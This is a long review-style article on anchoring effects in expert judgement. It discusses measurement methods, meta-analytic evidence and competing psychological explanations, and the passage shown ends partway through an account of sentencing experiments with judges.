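# Anchoring effects on expert judgement, and whether clinical decision support can correct them

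## What is an anchoring effect, and how is it measured?

An anchoring effect is a shift in a person's judgement towards a number or other suggestion, called the anchor, that the person considered beforehand. Psychologists have reported the effect in estimates of river lengths and house prices, in prison sentences, and in guesses at the likelihood of nuclear war. Clinicians also often make numerical judgements, such as how likely a blood clot is or how long a patient will live. Many now do so with clinical decision support, which is software that gives them case-specific estimates, alerts, diagnoses or recommendations. This software could displace a misleading anchor that the clinician already holds, or supply a new one.

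The best-known demonstration is an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. Each participant first judged whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations' members, and then estimated the true percentage by moving up or down from the wheel's number. The median estimate was 25 in the group that received the number 10, and 45 in the group that received 65. The number was irrelevant to the question, so the two groups' estimates should have been similar if participants had ignored it. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

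### The designs

Most later experiments keep Tversky and Kahneman's two steps. Participants first judge whether the true value is higher or lower than an anchor, then give their own estimate. The first step makes sure that they attend to the anchor, as Chapman and Johnson (2000) point out in *Incorporating the Irrelevant*. They also note that researchers use "anchoring" for the procedure, the result, and the mental process thought to link them. An anchoring effect is the result, and psychologists still dispute the process that produces it.

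Some experiments do without the comparison question. In one that Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, describe, estate agents valued a house from a ten-page booklet that happened to include a listing price, and their valuations followed whichever price the researchers had printed there. In others people produce the anchor themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave school students five seconds to estimate a product; those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1 gave a median of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from there. (The answer is 40,320.)

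Another design uses an anchor that has no link to the question. Mussweiler and his co-authors describe an experiment in which people copied out five pages of numbers between 4,421 and 4,579 and then estimated how many students at the University of Virginia would get cancer over the next 40 years. They gave higher estimates than people who had copied five pages of words. The effect seems to require a good deal of exposure to the numbers. In the same series of studies, according to Chapman and Johnson, five pages of sums on large numbers raised the cancer estimates, but one page did not.

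The way people give their answers may matter as much as the way the anchor is presented. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 898 participants in all. The two that used the classical design found anchoring effects. Results were mixed when people answered on a visual scale, and there was no effect when they only had to choose between two answers. The tasks also differed, so answer format may not fully explain these results. Still, many of a doctor's decisions are choices, such as whether to order a scan, and findings from experiments with typed estimates may not apply to them.

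### Putting a number on the shift

The anchoring index is the difference between the estimates of the high-anchor and low-anchor groups, divided by the difference between the two anchors. For the wheel experiment:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the two groups' estimates were as far apart as the anchors. At 0.36, raising the anchor by ten points raised the typical estimate by three to four points.

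Comparing the high and low groups cannot show which anchor moved the estimates. If people who never saw the wheel would have guessed 25, then only the 65 had an effect. Testing this takes a third group that sees no anchor. Jacowitz and Kahneman used such a group in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*. Its members estimated a set of quantities, and the experimenters used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors for everyone else. For the length of the Mississippi, the anchors were 70 and 2,000 miles. According to *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a LessWrong post that collects the original figures, the median estimate was 800 miles with no anchor, 300 with the low anchor and 1,500 with the high one.

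The index for the river is therefore 1,200 / 1,930, or about 0.62. With the third group one can also work out each side separately, by dividing the shift away from 800 by the distance between 800 and the anchor:

| Comparison | Shift in the median | Distance | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| High anchor against low anchor | 1,200 miles | 1,930 miles | 0.62 |
| High anchor against no anchor | 700 miles | 1,200 miles | 0.58 |
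| Low anchor against no anchor | 500 miles | 730 miles | 0.68 |

The Mississippi is roughly 2,300 miles long, so the high anchor moved estimates a long way towards the truth, while the low anchor made poor estimates worse. The index measures how far an anchor moves estimates. Finding out whether the anchor made them less accurate requires the right answer as well as the no-anchor group's estimates.

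Researchers can calculate the anchoring index without knowing the right answer, which is useful because a prison sentence has no true value and a patient's true risk often can't be looked up. The index is less useful when the anchors are extreme. Chapman and Johnson recount an experiment on the year of Einstein's first visit to the United States, in which the absurd anchors 1215 and 1992 shifted estimates just as much as the plausible anchors 1905 and 1939. These equal shifts give very different indices because the shift is divided by 777 years in one case and 34 in the other. An index therefore means little unless the reader knows how far apart the anchors were.

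The other common measure, Cohen's d, is the difference between two groups' averages expressed in standard deviations, so a d of 0.5 means the groups differ by half the usual spread of individual answers. Because d depends on that spread, it can move in the opposite direction to the raw shift. This seems to have happened in Many Labs, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments and put four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions to about 5,000 people. The gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups was smaller than in the original on every question, yet the standardised effect was larger. The LessWrong post gives two possible reasons: the new participants' answers may have bunched more tightly, or the two teams may have calculated the effect differently.

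### Irrelevant anchors, informative anchors and three neighbouring terms

The number from the wheel of fortune was an irrelevant anchor, meaning that it carried no information about the right answer. A listing price is an informative anchor, since sellers usually have some idea what a house is worth. Chapman and Johnson give the example of someone who values an inherited chair by starting from a local dealer's price for a similar one and adjusting for the difference in condition, which is a good method. They prefer to study irrelevant anchors because any influence from those is plainly a bias. With an informative anchor, some movement towards it is reasonable, so the experimenter has to show that people moved too far.

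In practice, the line between arbitrary and informative anchors is not always clear. *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2022), which pools the raw data of 96 anchoring studies, sorts anchors into four types: openly random, given without explanation, relevant to the question, and self-generated. Anchors given without explanation are the hardest to place, because the experimenter may regard "more or less than 2,000 miles?" as arbitrary while a participant could reasonably suppose that the number was chosen for a reason. People can see even openly arbitrary numbers as informative. According to the LessWrong post, when Chapman and Johnson asked people about anchors taken from their own social security numbers, about a third said they had thought the numbers were informative.

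In medicine, diagnostic anchoring means staying with a first diagnosis despite later evidence. For example, a doctor diagnoses a headache as migraine, the patient develops a fever and a stiff neck, and the team goes on treating migraine. This need not involve a number, and there was usually some reason for the first diagnosis. The anchoring effect that psychologists study involves a number that shifts a later estimate. A surgeon who is asked whether a patient's risk of dying in an operation is above or below 20% would then estimate a higher risk than if the question had mentioned 2%. Experiments that use a wheel of fortune to generate the number are direct evidence about this numerical effect, but only suggestive about diagnostic anchoring.

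Confirmation bias means seeking or weighing evidence in ways that favour what one already believes, as when a doctor who suspects gallstones asks about fatty meals but never about chest pain on exertion. It may contribute to diagnostic anchoring, but it can also act on a belief the doctor has held for years. Automation bias means accepting an automated system's output without enough checking, as when an ECG machine prints "normal" above an abnormal heart trace and the doctor signs the sheet without reading the trace. A clinician who read the trace, thought hard about it and still ended up too close to the printed verdict would be showing an anchoring effect, and telling that clinician to check more carefully might not help.

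### How large the effect is, and what shrinks it

The largest summary of the numerical experiments is *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* (Schley and Weingarten, 2026), a meta-analysis, or statistical pooling of earlier results, in *Management Science*. It covers 2,601 effect sizes, 1,280 of them from comparisons of a high anchor with a low one. The estimated effect is a Hedges' g of 0.825 (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). Hedges' g is Cohen's d with a small correction for small samples. If answers follow a bell curve, a g of 0.825 means that a random member of the high-anchor group gives a higher estimate than a random member of the low-anchor group about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

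Publication bias, the tendency to publish successes and shelve failures, does not explain away the anchoring effect. The effect stayed large after Schley and Weingarten corrected for this bias, and Röseler and Weber's team found no difference between published and unpublished studies in a dataset covering 21,359 participants.

The average hides real differences between experiments. Schley and Weingarten report a heterogeneity statistic, I², of 93.73%, which means that these differences account for nearly all the variation in results and chance for very little. The narrow confidence interval applies only to the average, so it doesn't predict the result of the next experiment, much less the effect on a particular hospital ward.

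Some of the differences follow a pattern. Effects were smaller, or absent, when people merely saw a number in passing, when the anchor measured something other than what they were estimating, and when the number was random. They were also smaller when experimenters paid for accuracy, used a debiasing measure (such as a warning, a prompt or a change of procedure), or told people on which side of the anchor the truth lay. But these comparisons are between studies, and studies with random anchors, for example, may differ from the rest in other ways too. To address this, the researchers ran an experiment with 1,968 participants and fixed the plan in advance. They reported it in *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the meta-analysis, and in more detail in *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*.

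The experiment and the meta-analysis gave different results on whether paying people to be accurate reduces anchoring. Incentives had little or no effect in the experiment, and Chapman and Johnson's review of four earlier attempts had found three failures and one marginal success. Payment probably does not do much. Debiasing measures reduced the effect in both the meta-analysis and the experiment, which is more encouraging than the older literature, where warnings to ignore the anchor had failed.

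The two agree fairly well on random numbers. In the experiment, anchors that carried less information about the answer had less effect. Studies of what people will pay or accept for goods suggest the same, with some exceptions. The LessWrong post describes two experiments that found no effect when participants watched the experimenters' dice produce the anchor, or rolled the dice themselves, and then named a selling price. Earlier studies that used digits from people's social security numbers had found large effects. *Anchoring on valuations and perceived informativeness* (2023), an online experiment, tested the obvious explanation, that people anchor on a random number when they half suspect that it means something. It found the opposite, with people anchoring more strongly the more they learned about how the anchor was produced. Chapman and Johnson found an effect even among participants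 who had called the anchor uninformative.

Irrelevant numbers can move estimates, as the wheel-of-fortune experiment showed, but on average they move them less than other anchors do, and sometimes not at all. The popular claim that any number will work as an anchor is therefore too strong. The evidence is weakest for numbers that merely happen to be in view, where several replications have failed. An anchor's effect also depends on the scale of the estimate. In one study that Chapman and Johnson review, Toronto residents considered paying either $25 or $200 to clean up some lakes. The higher figure raised their estimates of the average contribution from $14 to $36, but made no reliable difference to their estimates of the percentage of residents who would pay $100.

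An anchor is most likely to work when people pay attention to it, when it is on the same scale as their answer, and when it might be informative. A computer-generated risk percentage meets all three conditions when it is shown to a clinician who has to estimate the risk as a percentage.

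## Why does a meaningless number pull an estimate?

Psychologists have offered at least five explanations for the anchoring effect. Which one is right matters for correcting the effect, because a remedy must act on the cause. In their review, Chapman and Johnson distinguish three stages at which an anchor could act: when people gather information about a case, when they weigh it, and when they turn the resulting judgement into a number. They warn that if the anchor skews the gathering, help at a later stage will probably fail.

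In an invented case, a patient comes to hospital with sudden breathlessness and a sharp pain in the chest, which can be signs of a clot in the lung. Without any prompting, the doctor would estimate a 30% chance of a clot. But the doctor first has to say on a form whether the chance is more or less than 90%. The doctor answers "less" and then estimates 50%. The five explanations differ over what happened between those two answers.

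### Insufficient adjustment

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start at the anchor and move away from it, but not far enough. Röseler and colleagues describe the steps that later researchers added to this idea. The doctor checks whether 90% seems plausible, decides that it doesn't, and tries lower numbers, first 75%, then 60%, then 50%, stopping at the first one that seems plausible. If the doctor would accept anything between 15% and 50%, starting from 1% and moving up would lead to an estimate of 15%.

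People adjust away from an anchor only when it lies outside the range they find plausible. *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (Strack and Mussweiler, 1997) points out that anchors from $65,900 to $83,900 shifted valuations of a house actually listed at $74,900. All of those prices were plausible, so nobody had an obvious reason to adjust away from them.

*Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* (Chapman and Johnson, 1999) explains another problem that Jacowitz and Kahneman's experiment raises for the idea that people adjust from an anchor. About 15% of the people who saw no anchor gave estimates above the number later used as the high anchor. When a second group was asked whether the true value was above or below that anchor, far more than 15% said it was above. The anchor had affected these people before they gave any estimate, so they had nothing yet to adjust.

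Epley and Gilovich (2004), in *Are adjustments insufficient?*, tried to limit the adjustment theory to anchors that people produce themselves and know to be close but wrong. Someone who doesn't know the freezing point of vodka, for example, may start from 0°C, where water freezes, and go down. On this view, a doctor who starts from the usual rate of clots among patients with chest pain is adjusting, but a doctor who has just read "90%" on a form is not. Researchers have since dropped the distinction, according to Röseler and colleagues.

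If adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should stop sooner and end up closer to the anchor. Earlier tests of this prediction gave mixed results, and none was preregistered, meaning that the researchers had not put their plan on record before collecting data. Röseler's team preregistered all four experiments in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, published in *Meta-Psychology*.

| Task | Participants | Time allowed | Anchoring effect | Stronger under time pressure? |
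|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type the lengths of rivers | 180 | 2 minutes in all, or no limit | Large | No |
| Mark distances between cities on a line | 290 | 4, 10, 16 or 22 seconds each | Mostly reversed | No |
| Choose between two counts of the letter b | 60 | 1 second, or no limit | None | No |
| Type answers to Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions | 368 | 7 seconds each, or no limit | Large | No |

In the river experiment, the high anchors were twice the true length and the low anchors half of it. People with a time limit gave estimates 1,629 km longer for the high-anchor rivers than for the low-anchor ones, although the two sets were about equally long. Without a limit, the gap was 1,507 km. The difference between the two gaps is in the predicted direction but tiny (d = 0.09, 95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.38). In the last experiment, people with a limit answered in 4.2 seconds on average,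 compared with 9.9 for the others, but the anchoring effect was no larger. Across all four experiments, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086.

The city and letter experiments should count for less, because neither had a normal anchoring effect for time pressure to strengthen. In the city experiment, raising the anchor by 100 km lowered the estimates by about 56 km. The other two experiments are good evidence against a steady adjustment away from the anchor. A defender of the theory could reply that hurried people adjust faster, or that the whole process takes a fraction of a second. Röseler's team doubts the second reply, because people can report their adjustments one step at a time when experimenters ask them to. The team wants to keep a version of the theory in which people overshoot and then adjust back. That version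 would account for the team's results, but it no longer makes the prediction that made the theory easy to test.

In *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018), Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people also stop early because they avoid adjustments that feel extreme. Someone starting from 90% may feel that coming down 40 points is enough, and more time wouldn't change that.

If the doctor simply stopped adjusting too soon, a warning, a reward for accuracy or a few more minutes of thought should help, but the evidence that they do is poor. Paying people for accuracy has little effect. Epley and Gilovich's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006) is a main support for the theory, but the replication atlas of FORRT, an open-science group, lists one failed and one mixed attempt to repeat its findings. In the failed attempt, the researchers found evidence against the claim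 that a warning changes how far people adjust from their own anchors.

### Selective accessibility

Strack and Mussweiler place the cause earlier, in the comparison question itself. To decide whether 90% is too high, the doctor briefly imagines that the chance really is 90% and checks whether the patient fits. This brings to mind facts that fit, such as last week's long flight, the swollen calf and the fast pulse. The doctor doesn't think of the cough that started days before the pain, though a question about 1% would have brought it to mind. When the doctor then gives an estimate, the flight and the calf are still fresh, so they count for more than they should.

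If this is right, the pull should depend on what the number was about. Strack and Mussweiler asked 32 students whether a dimension of the Brandenburg Gate or of Cologne Cathedral was more or less than a given figure, which for the gate was either 150 or 25 metres. Some students then estimated the same dimension, and others switched, for example from the gate's height to its width. Estimates from the high-anchor and low-anchor groups differed by 1.75 standard deviations when the dimension stayed the same, but by only 0.24 when it changed. The students who switched had seen the same numbers in the same units as those who didn't, so the numbers alone can't explain the gap. With roughly eight students in each group, though, both effect sizes are very uncertain.

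Other experiments tested for the skewed recall directly. Chapman and Johnson describe one in which people judged whether Germany's average temperature was above or below an anchor of either 5°C or 20°C. The low anchor made people quicker to recognise words like "snow", and the high anchor made them quicker to recognise words like "sun". In another, people listed what came to mind about the river Elbe, and their thoughts fitted a long river or a short one depending on the anchor. Lawyers in a sentencing study also recalled different arguments after high and low anchors.

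In Chapman and Johnson's experiments, prompting people to think of how the thing they were judging differed from the anchor reduced the anchoring effect, even when they knew the anchor was random. Prompting for similarities made no difference, presumably because people were already thinking of them. This supports the idea that an anchor brings similarities to mind, but a reason to move away from the anchor would also help someone who had adjusted too little.

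Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, tried to repeat a finding that had supported the theory, from the earlier study *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks*. They failed in four experiments, and a fifth with a different method also gave no sign of selective accessibility. Röseler and colleagues count the theory as falsified, based on this work and a separate study by the psychologist Štěpán Bahník. That seems too strong, because Harris and colleagues themselves concluded that some earlier tests, including the one they had repeated, had a shaky theoretical basis. Failing to replicate such a test removes support for the theory without refuting it. Still, the direct evidence that anchors change what people recall is weaker than it looked twenty years ago.

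The doctor would need to consider more evidence. Someone could ask what evidence there is against a clot, or the doctor could reread the notes and find the cough. Thinking harder about the facts already in mind would not help much, since they are a skewed selection.

### Numeric priming

Perhaps the number 90 stays active in the doctor's memory whatever the question was about, so 90 and nearby numbers come to mind first when the doctor estimates a percentage. If so, a pulse of 90 on the monitor should have much the same effect as a question about a 90% risk.

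*A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) tested the effect of an arbitrary number on the estimates of 116 students. Students in the anchor groups drew a slip of paper from a bag in which every slip was marked 1,930. Some compared this number with the number of countries in the United Nations, and others with the number of physicians in the local phone book. All of the students then estimated the number of countries. Among students who knew little about the subject, both anchor groups gave higher estimates than students without an anchor, and the effect was only slightly weaker for those who had compared the number with physicians. Students who rated themselves as knowledgeable showed no effect.

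A larger experiment with 549 students tested whether an "identification number" between 1928 and 1935 affected their later estimates of how many physicians the phone book listed. The more closely students had to look at the number, the more it moved their estimates. The effect was small when they only checked the colour of the ink (a correlation of 0.16), moderate when they compared it with a nearby number (0.29), and large when they compared it with the number of physicians (0.48). Most students didn't notice the effect, which makes a warning about it hard to act on. Of those who received a number, 79% said it had not affected their answer, yet they estimated 322 physicians on average, compared with 221 among students without a number.

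Sums are a cleaner test because people have little to recall and no sensible reason to start from the anchor. Smith and Windschitl (2011), in *Biased calculations*, had 75 students say whether the answer to a sum such as 728 + 136 + 545 was larger or smaller than a random number, and then work it out. Their answers still leaned towards that number. The bias was larger when the sum stayed on the screen for 4 seconds than for 15, though this difference was only borderline in the first experiment and clearer in a second one with 32 students. Smith and Windschitl suggest that hurried people calculate less and guess more, so the anchor interferes more, though the result may also look like support for insufficient adjustment.

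Bahník reviewed the evidence for numeric priming in 2021 and concluded that the supporting studies tend not to replicate. The Brandenburg Gate experiment is also evidence against priming. Priming may contribute to anchoring when people have paid close attention to a number and have little other information.

Reducing guesswork would help correct anchoring. A doctor who adds up points on a validated risk score has less need for whatever number comes to mind. New facts about the patient would also help by giving the doctor something to calculate from.

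### Scale distortion

In 2012, Frederick and Mochon proposed that an anchor changes how people use the scale, not what they believe. A doctor who thinks a clot is "quite possible" would normally write 30%. After a question about 90%, the doctor still thinks a clot is "quite possible", but 30% now seems too small a number for that, so the doctor writes 50%. After a question about 1%, even 20% would seem large.

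There is good evidence that something like this happens. People's estimates of a giraffe's weight shift after they have estimated a raccoon's weight. When people compare an anchor with the price of a satnav, it shifts their estimate of a camera's price about as much as when they compare it with the price of the camera itself. Comparing the target with another object has no effect if no number is involved. Selective accessibility does not easily explain the raccoon result, since facts about raccoons don't help people judge a giraffe's weight.

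But a distortion of this kind should be brief, because the next number on the same scale ought to replace it. Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, designed an experiment to test this. In Prague, 512 people saw a display like a slot machine produce a random number from 1 to 1,000, and said whether an object, such as the Eiffel Tower, measured more or less than that many metres. They did this for thirteen objects, with a separate random number for each, and then estimated the size of each object in the same order. Twelve other questions in metres therefore came between each anchor and its estimate.

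The anchoring effect persisted, and moving from the lowest possible anchor to the highest raised an estimate by about 234 metres (95% confidence interval 173 to 294). Over the same range, the anchor for the previous object on the list raised it by about 18 metres, which is indistinguishable from zero. The previous estimate had a small and unreliable influence, which Bahník suspects arises because people tend to give similar answers in a row.

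Scale distortion could still explain the Prague results if participants settled on an estimate while answering the comparison question, or remembered the anchor when they gave their estimate later. Bahník accepts both possibilities, and thinks scale distortion explains well how one estimate affects the next, though that effect is small compared with the ordinary anchoring effect. Selective accessibility fits the Prague results more easily, since facts that came to mind during the comparison could still be fresh twelve questions later. Adjustment also fits them more easily, if people remembered the anchors.

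Fresh evidence would help least if an anchor changes only the number a doctor writes down, and not how likely the doctor feels the diagnosis to be. Suppose a doctor has seen a high anchor, and a blood test then makes a clot much less likely. The doctor's feeling would rightly drop from "quite possible" to "unlikely", but the doctor would still write too high a percentage for "unlikely". It would be better to ask what the doctor intends to do than to ask for a percentage. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors and Patients*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) found that anchors moved doctors' estimates but not their treatment choices, as one would expect if only the numbers had shifted.

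### Conversational inference

The doctor may also have made no mistake. People generally assume that a question has a point, an idea that psychologists take from the philosopher Paul Grice. The doctor may reason that nobody would ask about 90% unless somebody suspected a clot, and so raise the estimate. This would be sensible if a senior colleague had asked the question after examining the patient.

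Experimenters test this by using numbers that are obviously irrelevant. In one experiment that Chapman and Johnson recount, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the result as a year, and said whether Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe before or after it. People with higher digits tended to give later estimates of the true date, which was 451. Smith and Windschitl instead used absurd anchors, such as 11,243 for a sum whose answer was below 8,000, and still found the effect.

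These results show that conversational inference can't fully explain anchoring, though it may contribute. Random anchors have a smaller average effect, as one would expect if people often take an unexplained number as a hint. Some participants may also doubt what experimenters tell them. As Bahník admits, participants in Prague could not check that the slot machine was random.

The remedy here is to tell the doctor where the number came from. The doctor can then ignore it if it has no basis. If the source is good, the number's influence may not need correcting.

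### One mechanism or several

The simple version of insufficient adjustment, in which people move gradually away from the anchor until they run out of time or effort, is the hardest of the five explanations to defend. Scale distortion and numeric priming probably explain some special cases but little of the ordinary effect. Selective accessibility fits the widest range of results, including the one from Prague, but it is not established, given the failed replications. Conversational inference surely contributes whenever people could take the number as informative.

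None of these explanations has to cover every case, and Strack and Mussweiler never thought that theirs did. They expected an anchor to have no effect on people who know the answer. They expected people who meet an absurd anchor to rule it out from general knowledge and perhaps adjust to the edge of what is plausible. Only a plausible anchor would make people look for facts that fit it. They also suspected that anchoring worked differently in the experiments where people copied out pages of numbers. They wrote that anchoring seems to be an effect that different ways of thinking can produce, rather than a single way of thinking.

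The doctor with the form could be affected in several of these ways at once. The 90% may seem like a hint, the swollen calf may come to mind before the cough, and 50% may seem low next to 90%. If the doctor learned that the form's number was random, it would no longer seem like a hint, but the other two effects might remain.

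## Do judges' sentences follow numbers they know to be meaningless?

The law sets only a range of sentences for theft, and the judge must choose a number of months based on the facts of the case. Judges do this for a living, under rules meant to keep out irrelevant influences, so their sentencing is a good test of whether anchoring occurs outside the psychology laboratory.

Even judges who read the same file can disagree widely. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reviews a series of German experiments built mainly on two cases, a shoplifting and a rape. Legal experts helped to write the files, which contained witness statements and expert opinions, and participants also read the relevant parts of the penal code. Experienced judges' decisions ranged from acquittal to 15 months for the shoplifting, and from acquittal to five and a half years for the rape. With that much room for judgement,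 a meaningless number could plausibly affect the sentence.

### The German experiments

Mussweiler and colleagues describe a 2001 study in which trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience read the rape case and a sentencing demand of either 34 or 12 months. The demand came from a computer science student whom the researchers had cast as the prosecutor. Judges who considered 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who considered 12, an anchoring index of about 0.36 (8 / 22), the same as for Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune.

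In *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) tested anchors even less relevant to a case than a computer science student's opinion of it. In their first experiment, a journalist asked experienced legal professionals whether the sentence would be higher or lower than one year or, in the other group, three years. Those asked about three years gave sentences 32% longer than the other group, according to The Law Project's *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges*, an Australian summary of this research.

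The second experiment used the shoplifting case, in which a woman had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. The participants were judges and prosecutors at a training conference, with 13 years' experience on average. They read that the prosecutor demanded either three or nine months on probation, and were told clearly that this figure was random and reflected no legal expertise. Each participant marked the demand as too low, too high or just right, and then gave a sentence. Charts in *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?*, an article from the behavioural science firm The Decision Lab, show average sentences of about four months after the low demand and six after the high one.

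Participants might not have believed that the number was random, so in the third experiment they produced it themselves. They threw a pair of dice and wrote the result into the questionnaire as the prosecutor's demand. The researchers had loaded the dice so that the demand was always three or nine months. Sentences averaged about five months after a three and eight after a nine. The participants were junior lawyers with some initial experience of criminal courts, but people often retell the story with experienced judges throwing the dice. The Decision Lab makes this mistake and also gives the sentences in years instead of months.

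Seventy-nine percent of the junior lawyers said the dice throw was not relevant to their decision. Englich suggests that the other 21% had noticed its influence on them and were admitting it, since they were asked after choosing a sentence. Or they may have misunderstood the exercise, in which case the number was not meaningless to them.

The anchoring index was about 0.33 for the random demand (2 / 6) and 0.5 for the dice (3 / 6). None of these experiments had a group without an anchor, so they can't show whether the high anchor raised sentences, the low anchor lowered them, or both.

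A fourth experiment tested how the number affected people's thinking. It followed the dice procedure, but between the comparison and the sentence, participants sorted words that stood for arguments for or against the defendant. They worked as quickly as they could, pressing one key for incriminating words and another for exculpatory ones. They sorted the incriminating words much faster after a high throw than after a low one. This fits selective accessibility, though it doesn't show that the quicker recall caused the longer sentences.

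*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, reports the effect sizes for the first three experiments and for the study with the student. The last column of the table gives the confidence intervals, converted to Cohen's d.

| Source of the anchor | Participants | Anchors | Cohen's d | 95% interval (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science student | 16 judges | 12 or 34 months | 0.92 | −0.3 to 2.2 |
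| Journalist's question | 42 legal professionals | 1 or 3 years | 0.83 | 0.1 to 1.5 |
| Demand described as random | 39 judges and prosecutors | 3 or 9 months | 0.71 | 0.0 to 1.4 |
| Loaded dice | 52 junior lawyers | 3 or 9 months | 0.80 | 0.2 to 1.4 |

### Small samples and missing studies

The effects in the table are large, but the intervals are so wide that each experiment is compatible with anything from almost no effect to a very large one. The experiment with the student, the one most often cited as evidence that experienced judges are susceptible, had 16 participants, and its interval includes zero. All four results are in the same direction, which would be unlikely if the numbers had no influence.

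Publication bias can also produce a run of small experiments that all find an effect. Bystranowski and colleagues looked for signs of this across research on legal anchoring. They pooled 93 effects from 29 studies, with 8,549 participants, and separated the two usual designs. Comparisons of a high anchor with a low one gave an average d of 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.12), and comparisons of an anchor with no anchor gave 0.58 (0.44 to 0.73). The first figure is larger because the two anchors pull the groups in opposite directions.

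They then applied a correction called trim-and-fill. Without publication bias, small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average, because their errors go in both directions. If the small studies with weak results are absent, the method adds imaginary ones to restore the balance and recalculates the average. It added 14 effects to each design, and the averages fell to 0.62 and 0.40. At a d of 0.62, a random person from the high-anchor group would give a higher figure than a random person from the low-anchor group about 67% of the time, down from 74% at 0.91.

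Trim-and-fill works poorly when the true effect varies from study to study, as it surely does here. The corrected figures are therefore rough, but they suggest that publication bias accounts for about a third of the average effect in the literature. If the same is true of the German experiments, their real effects would be nearer 0.5 than 0.8.

A direct replication would be a better check, but the 29 studies include none with judges. Bystranowski and colleagues, whose search ended in 2019, asked researchers to replicate the existing experiments. The claim that judges follow random numbers therefore still rests heavily on small samples from one research group.

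### Does it matter whether the number means anything?

Most of the pooled effects are weak evidence on whether judges follow meaningless numbers. The anchors were typically the sum a plaintiff demanded or a legal cap on damages, and most participants were lay people playing jurors. Bystranowski and colleagues sorted the anchors by relevance to see whether relevance made a difference.

| Relevance of the anchor | d, high against low anchor | d, anchor against no anchor |
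|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Potentially relevant, such as a party's demand | 1.08 | 0.57 |
| Relevant, such as awards in similar cases | 0.65 (two effects only) | 0.59 |

Irrelevant anchors had a clear effect in both designs. Their effect was noticeably weaker than that of the parties' demands in one design and almost the same in the other, but none of the differences between anchor categories was statistically reliable.

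Irrelevant anchors also differ in kind. Some are numbers that the law forbids judges to consider, such as an offer made in settlement talks. That offer is good evidence of what the parties think the case is worth, so a judge who followed it would break a legal rule without making an error of estimation. Others, such as the cost of renovating a courtroom, have no bearing on the case.

A few experiments compared meaningless and meaningful numbers directly. For one by Glöckner and Englich, the meta-analysis gives a d of 0.74 for irrelevant anchors and 1.49 for relevant ones, with 44 people in each comparison. For another by Reyna and colleagues, it gives 0.54 for meaningless numbers and 0.93 for meaningful ones, again with 44 people each. Both results suggest that a meaningless number has perhaps half the effect of a meaningful one. However, Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*,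 cite the Glöckner and Englich experiment as finding no anchoring from irrelevant numbers, which doesn't fit a d of 0.74.

### Larger experiments with sitting judges

The best evidence on sitting judges outside Germany comes from *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015), which tested more than 600 trial judges in three countries on invented cases. Judges awarded more compensation when they knew of a legal cap on it. They gave shorter sentences when they had to answer in months rather than years. Judges who had just given a minor offender a few months in prison gave a serious offender far less time than judges who sentenced the serious offender first.

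Several of the anchors in this programme carried little or no information. In an earlier experiment, a defendant filed a hopeless motion arguing that a serious injury claim was worth less than the $75,000 a federal court requires. Judges who ruled on the motion then awarded 29% less than judges who didn't (d = 0.42, 116 judges). In another experiment, the plaintiff mentioned an award from a television court show. The meta-analysis lists a d of 0.69 for the first version, with 82 judges, and for the version in the 2015 paper, 0.33 for a low award and 0.14 for a high one, with about 150 judges in each comparison.

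The team then tested a plainly irrelevant anchor, as they describe in *The Bizarre Effects of Anchoring*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. They asked 526 judges from seven jurisdictions to fine a bar that had broken a noise ordinance by putting a band on its outside deck late at night. Half of the judges read that the bar was called Roadhouse 58, after its street address, and the others read that it was called Roadhouse 11,866. The median fine was $1,000 for Roadhouse 58 and $1,683 for Roadhouse 11,866 (p = 0.04). Seven judges fined Roadhouse 11,866 exactly $11,866.

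This experiment had more than ten times as many participants as any of the four in Germany, and its effect was much smaller. The reported test statistic corresponds to a d of about 0.18, compared with 0.71 to 0.92 in the German experiments. The anchoring index is only about 0.06, though it is not very informative when the anchors are this far apart. A p-value of 0.04 is weak support for a surprising claim, and a single failed replication would put the claim in doubt. Taken at face value, the result suggests that a meaningless number in the file shifts judges' sentences, but by an amount that a small experiment would usually fail to detect.

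### The comparison step

The German experiments and the roadhouse experiment differ in procedure as well as size. The German participants had to compare the anchor with their own view before they gave a sentence, either by answering the journalist's question or by marking the demand as too high or too low. The American judges did not have to say whether the fine should be above or below $11,866. No court requires a judge to make such a comparison with a number that everyone knows to be random.

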